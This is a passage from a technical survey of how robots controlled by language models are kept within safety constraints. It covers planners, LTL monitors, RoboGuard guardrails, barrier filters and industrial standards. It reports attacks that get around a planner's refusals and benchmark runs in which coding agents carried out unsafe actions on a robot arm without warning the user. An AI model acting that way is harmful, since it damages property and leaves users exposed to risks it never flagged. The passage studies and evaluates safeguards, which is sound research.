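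### A block under another block

In one example, the user wants a green block in a bowl, but an orange block is sitting on top of the green one. The model's first plan, in simplified form, is:

```
def plan(dx, dy):
    pick(green_block)
    place(bowl_x + dx, bowl_y + dy, bowl_z)

# dx and dy: anywhere from -0.04 to 0.04 m
```

The two open parameters move the drop point by up to 4 cm in each direction, but they don't affect the first pick. In that step, the gripper comes down on the orange block and the software reports a collision between them, so every sample fails.

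The model responds by adding two steps to the start of the plan. The robot now picks up the orange block and puts it down somewhere on the table, then moves the green block as before. The new plan has four open parameters, because the orange block can be put down anywhere within the table's bounds. The solver looks for a spot where the gripper can release the orange block without hitting anything else.

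PRoC3S would also have tested the spots where CaP-Agent0 put down its cubes without checking in the tower task. But sampling can only vary the values the model has left open, and no value of `dx` or `dy` in the first plan could have moved the orange block.

### Results against Code as Policies

Curtis and colleagues compared the systems on ten simulated tasks with ten trials each, using GPT-4 throughout. The table shows a selection, and the last row gives the average over all ten tasks.

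| Task | Code as Policies | PRoC3S without feedback | PRoC3S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a star among obstacles | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| Draw an arrow pointing at the biggest obstacle | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| Build a pyramid of three blocks | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Put the covered green block in a bowl | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Pack household objects near the table's centre | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Stack two household objects | 10% | 40% | 70% |
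| Average of all ten tasks | 22% | 46% | 73% |

With ten trials, results can vary a lot by chance. For example, PRoC3S never used feedback on the star task, so the difference between 100% and 80% there is due to chance. The gap between the averages is much too large to be.

Random variation alone didn't help. When the researchers added noise to the numbers generated by Code as Policies, it averaged 20%. The noise sometimes moved the arm clear of an obstacle, but it also distorted the star. Much of the benefit of PRoC3S seems to come from having the model specify which numbers can change without spoiling the task.

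The figures are the share of runs that ended in a correct state, as judged by the researchers. In PRoC3S, the robot runs a plan only after it passes the checkers, so a success in the simulator is also free of the violations the checkers test for. For Code as Policies, the table doesn't separate successes without a collision from those in which the arm hit something on the way.

On a real arm, PRoC3S completed 14 of 20 trials. Of the six failures, only one came from running out of time to find a plan. Three were failed grasps, and two were collisions even though the plan had passed in simulation.

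### What sampling costs

If a fraction p of all samples is valid, the chance of finding at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each sample has a 1% chance of being a valid plan, 300 samples will include at least one valid plan about 95% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, reaching the same success rate takes about 3,000 samples. Curtis and colleagues set a limit of 1,000 samples for the block and household-object tasks, which would be enough only 63% of the time at that 0.1% chance.

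The fraction of samples that are valid can shrink quickly as a task gets longer. Suppose each object has a 30% chance of landing in an acceptable place, independently of the others. With four objects, 0.8% of samples are valid, and 1,000 tries will almost certainly find one. With eight objects, less than 0.007% are valid, and 1,000 tries have only about a 6% chance of finding one. Curtis and colleagues suggest replacing the random search with backtracking or optimisation, which could keep the parts of a sample that work.

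The time also depends on how long each simulation takes. Drawing a shape around two obstacles took about 5,000 samples on average, but only 11 seconds. Packing household objects took 1,160 samples and nearly 11 minutes. The whole planning process for packing took about 12 minutes, compared with 16 seconds for Code as Policies. For the covered green block, the average was two minutes, most of it spent waiting for the language model.

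Feedback has limits too. Once the model made a wrong change to its plan, it rarely recovered in later rounds, and it sometimes couldn't solve longer tasks at all. If it finds no plan, the arm doesn't move, so this kind of failure is at least safe.

### VoxPoser draws maps of where to go and what to avoid

PRoC3S still relies on ready-made skills for the motion between two points. *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the language model influence the route itself. It divides the space around the robot into a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 cells, or voxels, and the model writes code that gives each cell a value.

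For the instruction "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase", one program finds the drawer handle and gives the cells there a high value on a target map. Another finds the vase and marks the cells within a chosen distance of it on an avoidance map. The software smooths both maps and combines them into a cost for each cell, and a planner then searches for a low-cost path for the gripper. Further maps can set the gripper's rotation, its speed, and where it opens and closes.

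The model writes the code once for each subtask, and the system reuses it as new camera data arrives. The robot carries out the first step of its path and plans again, five times per second. If somebody pushes the vase aside, the marked cells move with it.

Huang and colleagues compared VoxPoser with a variant of Code as Policies that could move, rotate and open or close the gripper but had no pick-and-place function. In one task, a real arm had to move above one object while staying away from another. VoxPoser succeeded in nine of ten trials and the variant in none. When people disturbed the robot or the objects, VoxPoser still succeeded in eight.

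Tests in simulation covered more kinds of constraint. Each range in the table runs between two success rates, one for familiar attributes (such as block colours and distances) and one for new ones, each measured over 20 episodes.

| Instruction | Code as Policies variant | VoxPoser |
|---|---|---|
| Move to a region of the table | 95–100% | 100% |
| Move to a position, staying a given distance from a block | 15–20% | 85–90% |
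| Move to a position, changing speed near a block | 0–10% | 95–100% |
| Push a block to a position | 20–25% | 75–80% |
| Push a block to a position, away from an obstacle | 0–10% | 45–55% |

The Code as Policies variant had little trouble moving to a region, so most of its failures on the second task probably came from the distance rule. VoxPoser handled that rule well when it applied only to the gripper. When the robot was pushing a block, an obstacle lowered VoxPoser's success rate by 20 to 35 percentage points, perhaps because the system then has to predict how the block will slide.

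VoxPoser's planner considers only the end of the arm, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so it doesn't protect the vase from the elbow.

### When breaking the rule is cheaper

VoxPoser's avoidance map is a soft constraint. The planner minimises a cost in which the target map has weight 2 and the avoidance map has weight 1, so a strong enough pull toward the target can outweigh the push away from the vase.

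The tray example shows how this can go wrong. The empty gripper's centre must stay 0.11 m from the centre of the tray. The straight route is 0.400 m long and spends 0.216 m inside this widened region. The safe route through (0.30, 0.08) is 0.466 m long. Suppose the planner minimises the length of the route plus a penalty w for each metre inside the region:

- Straight route: 0.400 + 0.216w
- Detour: 0.466

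The straight route is cheaper whenever w is less than 0.066 / 0.216, or about 0.31.

| Penalty w | Cost of straight route | Cost of detour | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.443 | 0.466 | Through the region |
| 0.3 | 0.465 | 0.466 | Through the region |
| 0.4 | 0.486 | 0.466 | Around it |
| 1.0 | 0.616 | 0.466 | Around it |

An engineer who knows this bench can choose a penalty above 0.31, but the threshold depends on the scene. With the block in the gripper, the region widens to 0.13 m and the safe detour becomes 0.100 m longer than the straight route, which raises the threshold to 0.39. A penalty of 0.35 would then keep the empty gripper out of the region but let the loaded one cross the tray. If other equipment on the bench made the shortest safe detour half a metre longer, the empty gripper would need a penalty of more than 2.3. Real planners also have more than two routes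 to choose from. A curved path along the edge of the widened region adds only 0.042 m, and a planner that can take it would avoid the straight route at a penalty of 0.19.

With a hard constraint, the planner discards every route that enters the region, however short the route is, and returns no plan if no other route exists. PRoC3S treats its constraints this way, since it rejects a sample for a single violation.

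A high enough soft penalty works much like a hard constraint, but to set it, engineers have to guess the longest detour the robot will ever need.

### ReKep writes constraints between points on objects

A map of cells can express "stay away from the vase" but is awkward for "keep the teapot upright". *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead represents objects by keypoints, a few numbered points such as the handle and spout of a teapot. Vision models propose the points, and the software draws their numbers on the camera image. GPT-4o then uses the image to write each constraint as a Python function f of the keypoints' positions, where f ≤ 0 means the constraint holds.

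For the tray, such a function could be 0.13 minus the horizontal distance in metres from a point on the block to the tray's centre. It is negative when the block is far enough away. Because cameras track the keypoints 20 times per second, the keep-out region would follow the tray if somebody moved it.

ReKep divides a task into stages and uses two kinds of function to separate goals from constraints within each stage. Sub-goal constraints must hold at the end of a stage, and path constraints must hold throughout it. When the robot pours tea, "the spout is above the cup" is a sub-goal constraint of the second stage, and "the teapot is upright" is a path constraint. If a path constraint fails, for example because someone takes the teapot out of the gripper, the system goes back to an earlier stage. *Robot-GST* (2026) uses the same two kinds of constraint.

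In the paper's formal definition, both are hard constraints. According to the appendix, however, the solver adds violations to its cost with large weights, which makes the constraints soft. This presumably helps it find an answer ten times per second. The weights may be large enough in practice, but the method doesn't guarantee that they are.

The prompt also restricts which constraints the model writes. It includes the line "You do not need to consider collision avoidance" and states that no path constraints are needed while the robot is reaching for an object. A model that followed these instructions would write no constraint to protect the tray while the robot reaches for the block. A separate term in the solver's cost function penalises collisions, using a distance map built from camera data. This term covers solid objects but not the empty space above the tray. It also ignores the 5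 cm around the start and end of each path, to keep the solver stable when sensor readings are noisy.

Huang and colleagues tested ReKep on seven real tasks with ten trials each. The system succeeded in 44.3% of trials when GPT-4o wrote the constraints and in 68.6% when people wrote them. VoxPoser succeeded in 10.0%, but the researchers had switched off its avoidance maps because these tasks didn't need them, so the comparison doesn't test avoidance.

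Two of the tasks counted as successful only if the robot met a constraint. In one, it had to keep a teapot upright until pouring. In the other, it had to put a book on a shelf without bumping the shelf or the other books. With GPT-4o's constraints, each task succeeded in three of ten trials. With constraints written by people, the teapot task succeeded in eight and the book task in six. The solver was the same in both conditions, so the difference comes from the keypoints and formulas it received. Huang and colleagues traced the failures to individual components and found that the largest cause was losing track of a keypoint, usually because something blocked the camera's view. Missing or wrongly chosen keypoints were also common, and the solver caused comparatively few failures.

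### A successor that starts from a video

A solver can also fail because it starts its search in a bad place. If an obstacle sits in the middle of the table, the robot can go around either side but not through it. A solver that improves its path by small changes may get stuck on a route through the obstacle, because no small change looks better.

*EmboAlign* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gets a better starting point from a model that generates video. The model produces several short clips of the task, and a second network ranks them by how physically plausible they look. A vision-language model writes keypoint constraints in the style of ReKep. The system takes the most plausible clip that satisfies these constraints, converts its motion into a path for the gripper, and adjusts that path using the same constraints.

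In one of the six tasks on a real arm, the robot had to put a block in place without touching or tipping a water bottle. A trial counted as a success only if the robot placed the block and avoided the bottle, so the result is a safe success rate. NovaFlow, one of the systems compared, follows generated video without constraints.

| System | Block placed, bottle untouched | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|
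| ReKep | 1 of 10 | 21.7% |
| NovaFlow | 4 of 10 | 25.0% |
| EmboAlign, constraints only | 2 of 10 | 28.3% |
| EmboAlign, video only | 3 of 10 | 23.3% |
| EmboAlign, constraints used to choose the video | 6 of 10 | 48.3% |
| EmboAlign, constraints also used to adjust the path | 8 of 10 | 68.3% |

Neither constraints nor video did well alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute ReKep's poor result with the bottle to its starting point. This explanation is plausible because adding video raised the number of successful trials from two to eight, although ten trials per system give only a rough estimate of the effect's size.

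The final adjustment is again soft. For each moment of the path, it adds the square of any violation to λ times the square of the distance from the original path, and minimises the total. Suppose the original path is a distance v inside a forbidden region at some moment, and the solver moves it out by m. The cost is

(v − m)² + λm²

which is lowest at m = v / (1 + λ). The path therefore stays inside the region by vλ / (1 + λ). If v is 22 mm and λ is 0.1, the remaining violation is 2 mm. Unlike the penalty per metre in the tray example, a squared penalty leaves a small violation for every λ above zero, because the last millimetre costs almost nothing. An engineer can correct for this by making the forbidden region slightly larger than it needs to be.

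EmboAlign failed in 19 of its 60 trials. In five of those failures, the model mixed up the numbers labelling neighbouring keypoints, so the solver used the wrong constraint.

### Who supplies the constraint, and is the scene right?

All of these solvers have to be given their constraints. In PRoC3S, an engineer writes the constraint checkers in advance. If a user says "stay out of region R", the language model may plan accordingly, but the system can't check the plan against that constraint until someone adds a checker for it. The new checker would have to examine the whole movement, and the skills would need a parameter that changes the route.

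VoxPoser and ReKep need no engineer at this point, because the model writes the constraints for each task. But in VoxPoser's tests of avoidance, the instruction always named the object or specified what to do near it. A model may also add constraints without being asked, as ReKep's does when it keeps a teapot upright, though its prompt included the upright teapot as an example. As in *Don't Do That!*, the solver can't correct a constraint that the model gets wrong.

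Constraints can also come from demonstrations. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) infers them from videos of people doing the task, without using a language model to propose any. It assumes that the person chose a nearly optimal movement, so a detour is evidence of something to avoid. The method also bounds how well a plan satisfies the learned constraints when the cameras locate the keypoints imperfectly. It can learn only from behaviour in the videos, so if nobody in them had a reason to go near the tray, they provide little evidence about where the keep-out region ends.

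Engineers can design the system so that the language model plays no part in avoiding ordinary collisions. In *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026), the language model chooses an object and a few settings within fixed limits, such as those for pouring, but cannot specify a position or a path. Software rejects malformed requests, turns valid ones into candidate motions, and sends the robot only motions that are within its reach and collision-free in the current model of the scene. The collision constraint is therefore built into the system, but only for objects that the cameras have detected.

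All of these guarantees depend on an accurate model of the scene, whether the constraint is hard or soft. Scenes also change after planning. The survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) calls careful planning necessary for safety but not sufficient, because disturbances matter most once the robot is moving. VoxPoser and ReKep handle this by replanning several times per second. In its trials on the real arm, PRoC3S carried out each approved plan to the end without observing the scene again.

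## Can a separate monitor stop a program that breaks a rule?

A monitor is software outside the language model that can check each action just before the robot carries it out, whereas a planner checks a route against the scene as the cameras last recorded it. In published tests, monitors work very well for rules about which places a robot visits and in what order, if the rule is correct and the monitor has accurate information. Rules about distance need a faster monitor that adjusts the arm's speed many times per second, and results so far are weaker.

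### Why reading the program first is not enough

Suppose a robot must stay out of the office, and the model writes this program:

```
for box in find_all('box'):
    goto_loc(box)
    pick_up(box)
    put(box, 'shelf')
```

The code doesn't mention the office. The program follows the rule if every box is in the hallway and breaks it if even one is in the office, so nobody can tell from the code alone whether it will break the rule. A simulation can help, but only with boxes already on the robot's map, and people may move a box after the simulation ends.

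When the program calls `goto_loc`, the argument is a specific box in a specific place, so software can check that one trip against the rule without analysing the rest of the program.

### Turning a rule into a formula

Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, built such a monitor for robots controlled by a language model. A person writes the rules in English, GPT-4 translates them into linear temporal logic (LTL), and an expert checks the translation.

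An LTL formula uses a few operators to combine propositions, which are true or false at each step. For example, the proposition `is_grabbed(phone)` is true whenever the robot is holding the phone.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| !p | p is false |
| p & q | p and q are both true |
| p → q | If p is true, so is q |
| X p | p is true at the next step |
| G p | p is true now and at every later step |
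| F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| p U q | q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that |
| p W q | As p U q, except that q may never become true if p stays true forever |

The rule "Never pick up the phone" becomes the formula G !is_grabbed(phone). "Do not enter A before B" becomes !agent_at(A) W agent_at(B), which means the robot must stay out of A until it reaches B. If it never reaches B, it can still comply by never entering A.

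With U in place of W, an easy mistake to make, the robot would also have to visit B eventually. The paper's translation prompt uses W for such rules, but one of its diagrams uses U for "Don't pick up pie before putting fish in fridge". Under that formula, a robot that leaves both the pie and the fish alone breaks the rule.

To translate a sentence into a formula, GPT-4 first finds the words that refer to objects, and software matches each one to the most similar entry in a list of known objects. GPT-4 then translates the sentence with letters in place of the objects, and software puts the names back. One sample translation in the prompt appears to be backwards. Its English sentence forbids going to B before picking up A, while its formula forbids picking up A before going to B.

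### Blocking an action and explaining why

Software converts the finished formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them. For "do not enter A before B", it looks like this:

| Current state | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot goes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| B not yet visited | Violation | B visited | B not yet visited |
| B visited | B visited | B visited | B visited |

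Before each action, the monitor works out which propositions the action would change and looks up the resulting state. If that state is a violation, the monitor blocks the action.

Yang and colleagues join all the rules into one formula and build a single automaton from it, so the monitor can catch an action that breaks no rule yet but makes a later violation unavoidable. Suppose one rule forbids going to the television, and another requires going to the television after any visit to the hallway. Entering the hallway breaks neither rule immediately, but the robot can then no longer satisfy both. The monitor blocks the hallway because the automaton has no path from there to an acceptable end.

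When the monitor blocks an action, GPT-4 writes an explanation, which is added to the prompt before the model chooses again. Without the explanation, the model would probably propose a similar action. In one example, a robot in the kitchen has to reach the toilet. It must enter the bedroom before the living room, and the living room before the bathroom.

| Proposed action | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Walk to the bathroom | Blocked, because the living room comes first |
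| Walk to the living room | Blocked, because the bedroom comes first |
| Walk to the bedroom | Allowed |
| Walk to the living room | Allowed |
| Walk to the bathroom, then the toilet | Allowed |

The monitor also checks whether the robot may stop. In another example, the robot delivered a book to a shelf, and the rules then required it to put some mail on a table and visit the television. It had passed through the hallway on the way, so another rule required it to visit a statue. The monitor rejected two attempts to finish before the robot had done all of this. The model never issued an action to go to the hallway, so a monitor that checked only the names of actions would have missed the requirement to visit the statue.

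### What the Safety Chip experiments found

Yang and colleagues first tested the system on 20 simulated household tasks, with one to five rules per task. One set of rules covered only rooms, and the other covered both rooms and objects. The table gives the task success rate followed by the safety rate, which is the share of runs that broke no rule.

| System | Rules about rooms | Rules about rooms and objects |
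|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the rules | 90% / 38% | 94% / 30% |
| GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt | 100% / 56% | 100% / 56% |
| The same, with rules reworded by experts | 100% / 54% | 96% / 62% |
| GPT-4 with the monitor, formulas unchecked | 76% / 84% | 88% / 94% |
| GPT-4 with the monitor, formulas checked by experts | 98% / 100% | 98% / 100% |

The perfect safety rates follow largely from the design of the test. The researchers count a violation when the robot enters a forbidden state of the automaton, which is what the monitor prevents, and the simulator supplies exact facts about the scene. Two other results are more informative: the monitor barely affected task success, and the safety and success rates both fell when nobody checked the formulas.

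The researchers then used Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in an indoor space with 23 objects and landmarks. They gave it two tasks with up to ten rules each and added a version of Code as Policies, which received the rules as comments in its prompt. The paper doesn't report how often a run was both successful and safe, but the other two figures limit the possible values:

| System | Task success | Safety rate | Both, possible range |
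|---|---|---|---|
| Code as Policies | 53% | 55% | 8–53% |
| Step-by-step planner, rules in prompt | 98% | 34% | 32–34% |
| Step-by-step planner with monitor | 98% | 100% | 98% |

Code as Policies had a safety rate of 70% with fewer than five rules and 40% with more than five. The step-by-step planner's rate fell from 75% to zero. In three further tests, the rules made the task impossible. Both systems without the monitor attempted the task anyway and broke the rules, while the system with the monitor stopped.

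The sample is small. The researchers used only two tasks and ran each twice with GPT-4's randomness set to zero, so the second run probably repeated much of the first. If they tested every number of rules from one to ten, each system had 40 runs. The gap between 34% and 100% is too large to be due to chance, but the exact rate at which Code as Policies got worse is much less certain. The researchers also assumed that the formulas contained no mistakes and that the robot had no mechanical failures.

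The comparison with Code as Policies has other problems. Its `goto_loc` function accepted a list of objects to avoid, so a program could leave part of the work to the robot's own planner. This may be why Code as Policies did better than the step-by-step planner when there were more than five rules. However, the sample programs in its prompt contained bugs. Some used undefined variables, and one left out a visit to the television that its comments required. Liang and colleagues had warned that such errors spread to the generated programs, so they may account for some of the failed tasks. Code as Policies also lacked the step-by-step planner's software for checking whether each action was possible.

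### Is code hard to combine with feedback?

Yang and colleagues left that software out because, they write, the code format makes it inherently hard to add feedback. This describes the 2022 system fairly well, since Codex wrote its program and never learned the result. It isn't true of code in general, because engineers can put a check in every function that moves the robot, as described earlier. In Python, such a check could look like this:

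```
def guard(name, primitive):
    def guarded(*args, **kwargs):
        reason = monitor.check(name, args, kwargs)
        if reason:
            raise RuleViolation(reason)
        result = primitive(*args, **kwargs)
        monitor.record_new_state()
        return result
    return guarded

allowed['goto_loc'] = guard('goto_loc', goto_loc)
```

Here `allowed` is the dictionary of functions that Code as Policies gives to a generated program. The program still calls `goto_loc`, but gets the guarded version. If the trip would break a rule, Python stops the program with an error that contains the reason, and the harness can send that error to the model. CaP-X already returns error messages between turns. The 2022 rule against names with double underscores would also help, because a program could otherwise use such names to reach the original function inside the guarded one.

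Responding to a block takes more work with a program than with a step-by-step planner. When the monitor blocks a planner's action, the planner only has to choose another one. A program may stop halfway, with a book in the gripper, and the model then has to write a new program that starts from that point. A program can also catch the error and carry on, or call the blocked function in an endless loop. The robot still obeys the rule in these cases, but the harness has to limit repeated attempts and report each block directly to the model.

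Later systems intercept generated code. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), a language model writes a controller for a simulated arm, and software limits the size of every movement the controller requests. The limit prevents sudden large movements, but many small ones could still take the arm into a keep-out region. If the code produces a runtime error, the arm receives a zero command for that step. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* describes Code-BT, which converts generated programs into behaviour trees, a standard structure for robot control, so that it can restrict execution and return feedback.

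*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Thea, a system that checks every call before it runs. The model can neither skip nor change these checks. When Thea blocks a call, it reports an ordinary failure to the model and gives the reason. The most important check concerns the robot's base. Thea uses a laser scanner to measure the free distance in four directions and includes the figures in the model's prompt. It measures again just before the base moves, since the earlier figures may be out of date. If no direction is clear enough, Thea blocks navigation. If the model requests a straight move that is longer than permitted, Thea shortens it to the limit, for example from 1 m to 0.6 m.

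Wang and colleagues call these protections an initial attempt and list force limits and safety around people as open problems. The distance check covers the base but not the arm, so Thea could park safely beside a table and then knock over a glass while reaching.

### Can a language model write the rules as well?

Experts checked every formula in the best Safety Chip results, which is impractical for a robot that enters a new building each day. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey et al., 2025) therefore uses a second language model instead of experts. Its system, RoboGuard, starts from three general rules: respect privacy, don't harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas. The second model receives these rules and the robot's current map, and writes LTL formulas for that place. If region 2 on the map is hazardous, it could write G !goto(region_2). The second model never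 receives the user's instruction, so the instruction can't cause it to leave out a rule.

Software checks each plan with an automaton built from the formulas. The robot carries out the plan if it passes; otherwise, RoboGuard falls back on the safety formulas. RoboGuard repeats this process as the map changes. In one test, a user told a wheeled robot to find a person and collide with them. At first the map contained no people, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, the second model wrote a formula that kept the robot away from that person.

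The researchers tested RoboGuard on seven kinds of harmful request, including entering a keep-out zone. When users deliberately tried to get around the planner's refusals, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that went ahead from 92.3% to under 2.5%. The robot still completed all the safe tasks with RoboGuard in place. When users made the harmful requests directly, the planner complied 1.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 0.2% with it. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that RoboGuard protects against hostile users than that it protects against ordinary mistakes.

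The automaton enforces its formulas exactly, so Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to missing or unsuitable formulas. The second model sometimes had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the office tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when this model reasoned step by step before writing the formulas, and 12.8% when it didn't.

RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, and it checks plans rather than movements. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) argues that RoboGuard doesn't supervise the robot continuously during execution or help it recover from a failure. *LabGuard* (2026) has a narrower scope and turns written laboratory rules into guards that can block a robot's action while the robot is working.

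All of these monitors need correct facts, including facts about what the robot has just done. In the book-delivery example, one rule required the robot to turn on a coffee machine before picking up the book. The robot touched the machine, and the monitor then allowed it to pick up the book. In a real kitchen, touching the machine might not have turned it on. Thea uses a separate evaluator to check whether each action worked, and updates its record of the scene only if the evaluator confirms that it did.

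Sometimes a change in the scene creates a problem that blocking an action can't fix. In an example from *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a robot is carrying a full cup towards an area where empty cups are forbidden, and the cup becomes empty on the way. The robot now needs to turn back, but its controller lacks a skill for that. INPROVF uses a language model to propose the skill, and formal verification software checks that the robot can then complete its task without breaking a rule.

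### Slowing down near an obstacle

A formula such as G !agent_at(office) gives a yes or no answer for each step. A moving arm also needs to slow down before it reaches a boundary. Engineers often do this with a control barrier function, written h, which is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For a gripper near a bottle, h can be the clearance between them. The robot has to satisfy

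dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the speed at which the clearance changes and α is a rate that the engineer chooses. If the clearance is 0.04 m and α is 1 per second, the clearance may shrink by at most 0.04 m/s. At 0.02 m, the limit is 0.02 m/s. A gripper that always approaches at the limit has a clearance of 0.04e^(−t) metres after t seconds, which keeps getting smaller but never reaches zero.

The filter changes the original command as little as possible. With the figures above, if the command is to move at 0.10 m/s towards the bottle and 0.05 m/s sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the bottle to 0.04 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts this quick geometric calculation with monitors that use vision-language models to interpret the scene about once per second.

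AEGIS, the filter introduced in *VLSA*, applies this method to the VLA π0.5. A vision-language model names the object most likely to be in the way. Other software finds that object in the images and encloses it in an ellipsoid, and h is the distance between this ellipsoid and the one around the gripper. AEGIS sets α to 10 per second, so at a clearance of 4 cm it allows an approach of up to 0.4 m/s. It corrects the command 20 times per second. Between corrections, a gripper moving at the highest permitted speed covers half the remaining distance, so it does not reach the boundary. With α above 20, it could cross the boundary before the next correction.

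### What AEGIS gains and loses

AEGIS averaged 67.5% task success and 68.9% collision avoidance on SafeLIBERO, compared with 57.8% and 17.1% for the VLA without the filter.

| Task group | Success without filter | Success with AEGIS | Avoidance without filter | Avoidance with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 59.3% | 68.5% | 14.0% | 68.0% |
| Goal | 60.0% | 82.8% | 20.0% | 76.5% |
| Object | 57.5% | 72.5% | 18.0% | 71.3% |
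| Long | 54.3% | 46.3% | 16.5% | 59.8% |

Success probably rose in the first three groups because a fallen obstacle can block the target. Collisions remained because sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, or the software misjudged an obstacle's position or made its ellipsoid too small. The rest of the arm, which the filter ignores, could also hit something. The guarantee in *VLSA* assumes no perception errors.

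On the two-part tasks, AEGIS completed fewer runs than the unfiltered VLA. Xu and colleagues argue that a filter can block a dangerous motion but can't supply a better one, and that this limitation does more harm when the arm has to get past an obstacle twice. If a command points straight at a bottle, the closest safe command is a slower one in the same direction, so the gripper creeps forward and stops until the VLA gives it a new command that gets it past. *VLSA* gives a different explanation, that when the filter pushes the arm away from an obstacle, the arm may end up in a position that was rare in the VLA's training, such as unusually high above the table, and the VLA then behaves erratically.

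Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. But success didn't drop in every test. When the arm could move but not rotate the gripper, AEGIS raised success on the two-part tasks from 35.8% to 43.8%. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* includes a table with matching averages, in which success rose in five of the eight scenes and fell in three. AEGIS performed about equally well with and without rotation, while the unfiltered VLA did much better with it. The filter may therefore prevent the VLA from taking advantage of rotation, though no experiment has tested this directly. SafeHarness, which plans a new route when the first one is blocked, completed at least 75% of the two-part tasks with either language model.

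A barrier filter could also run beneath a generated program, because the filter needs only the speed command and the obstacle's position. The functions the program calls would need a time limit. Otherwise, if the filter stopped the arm in front of a bottle, the program could wait forever for the arm to finish moving.

### What certified safety functions protect

Industrial robots already have monitors that work independently of the program. The International Organization for Standardization revised the main standard for them, ISO 10218, in 2025. According to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, the revision states more clearly what the safety functions must achieve. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the workplace around it. iTeh Standards' *Robotics*, a summary of Part 2, lists emergency and protective stops, speed limits, restricted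 spaces and minimum separation distances.

Part 2 also covers robots that share a workspace with people. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, describes three methods. A person can guide the robot by hand, the robot can adjust its speed to its distance from people, or the robot can limit its power and force so that contact doesn't cause injury. Under the last method, pushing an arm aside is treated differently from trapping a hand that can't move away.

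These functions meet the test for built-in constraint handling, since any program a model writes has to run within their limits. A restricted space could also keep the arm away from a tray that stays in one place. But the functions mainly protect people. They have no information about whether a cup is full or whether the robot should visit the bedroom before the living room. An arm that moves gently enough not to hurt anyone can still push a vase off a table.

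The standard also excludes most places where people would want a household robot. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), doesn't apply to consumer products, medical robots or service robots that the public can approach. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) excludes places open to the public, loads such as acids or molten metal, and the movement of a robot's mobile base. ANSI, the American standards body, notes that engineers can apply the standard's safety principles to robots outside its scope.

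## What happens when nobody states the constraint?

The planners and monitors described so far enforce only the rules someone has given them. At home, people rarely think of a rule until something goes wrong. Someone who tells a robot to put a cup of water on a coaster is thinking about the cup and may not notice the laptop between the robot and the coaster.

To protect the laptop anyway, a system has to get three steps right:

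1. Notice that a full cup and a laptop together call for a constraint.
2. Turn the constraint into something software can check, such as "while the gripper holds the cup, it stays out of the space above the laptop". This requires the laptop's position and outline.
3. Enforce the constraint with a planner or a monitor.

If the user states the rule, the system can skip the first step. *From Words to Safety* (2025) describes a navigation system for this easier case. A language model fits the user's instruction to a template, a vision system finds the objects and regions it refers to, and a filter changes the robot's motion as little as the rule allows.

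When nobody states the constraints, a system can translate and enforce only the ones it identifies. Suppose it identifies 30% of the constraints that matter, translates 90% of those correctly, and enforces 95% of the correct translations. It then respects about 26% of the constraints that matter. Perfect enforcement would raise that to only 27%, while identifying twice as many constraints would raise it to 51%.

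### A harmless request in a hazardous scene

ArmedAgent, the benchmark in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, includes robustness tasks in which a well-meaning user doesn't realise that a request is unsafe. Before any harm occurs, the agent should either decline or explain the risk and wait for confirmation.

In the benchmark, a risk counts as environment-grounded if recognising it requires a view of the scene as well as the instruction and general knowledge. For example, "turn on the switch" is harmless in most rooms, but in one task the switch powers a soldering iron lying on a wooden desk.

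The researchers ran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding agents, with a simulated robot arm. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with 17 cases run once each.

| Model | Unsafe outcomes | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 71% | 12 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 76% | 13 of 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 94% | 16 of 17 |
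| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 17 of 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 82% | 14 of 17 |

The researchers suggest that more capable agents complete harmful tasks more often. That may be right, but Astra's low and high settings differ by only four cases.

No model declined or asked for confirmation in any run. The researchers therefore classified every run without an unsafe outcome as a failed attempt, meaning that the agent missed the risk but failed to do the harmful thing. Because they had no category for an agent that took a safer route without saying so, the results don't show whether Astra was careful in any of its five safe runs at low effort.

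Astra also attempted two of these tasks on a real arm, once each. It rubbed a bare computer memory module with a wet tissue, and it spilled water over another module. The wrist camera had a clear view of the module beforehand, but Astra neither inspected it nor warned the user. The paper describes the water task inconsistently. The main text says the user asked Astra to carry a cup along a path over the module, but a caption says the instruction was to pour the liquid onto "the green circuit board". An agent could recognise the caption's request as harmful from the words alone, so that version is a weaker test of whether it notices an unstated risk.

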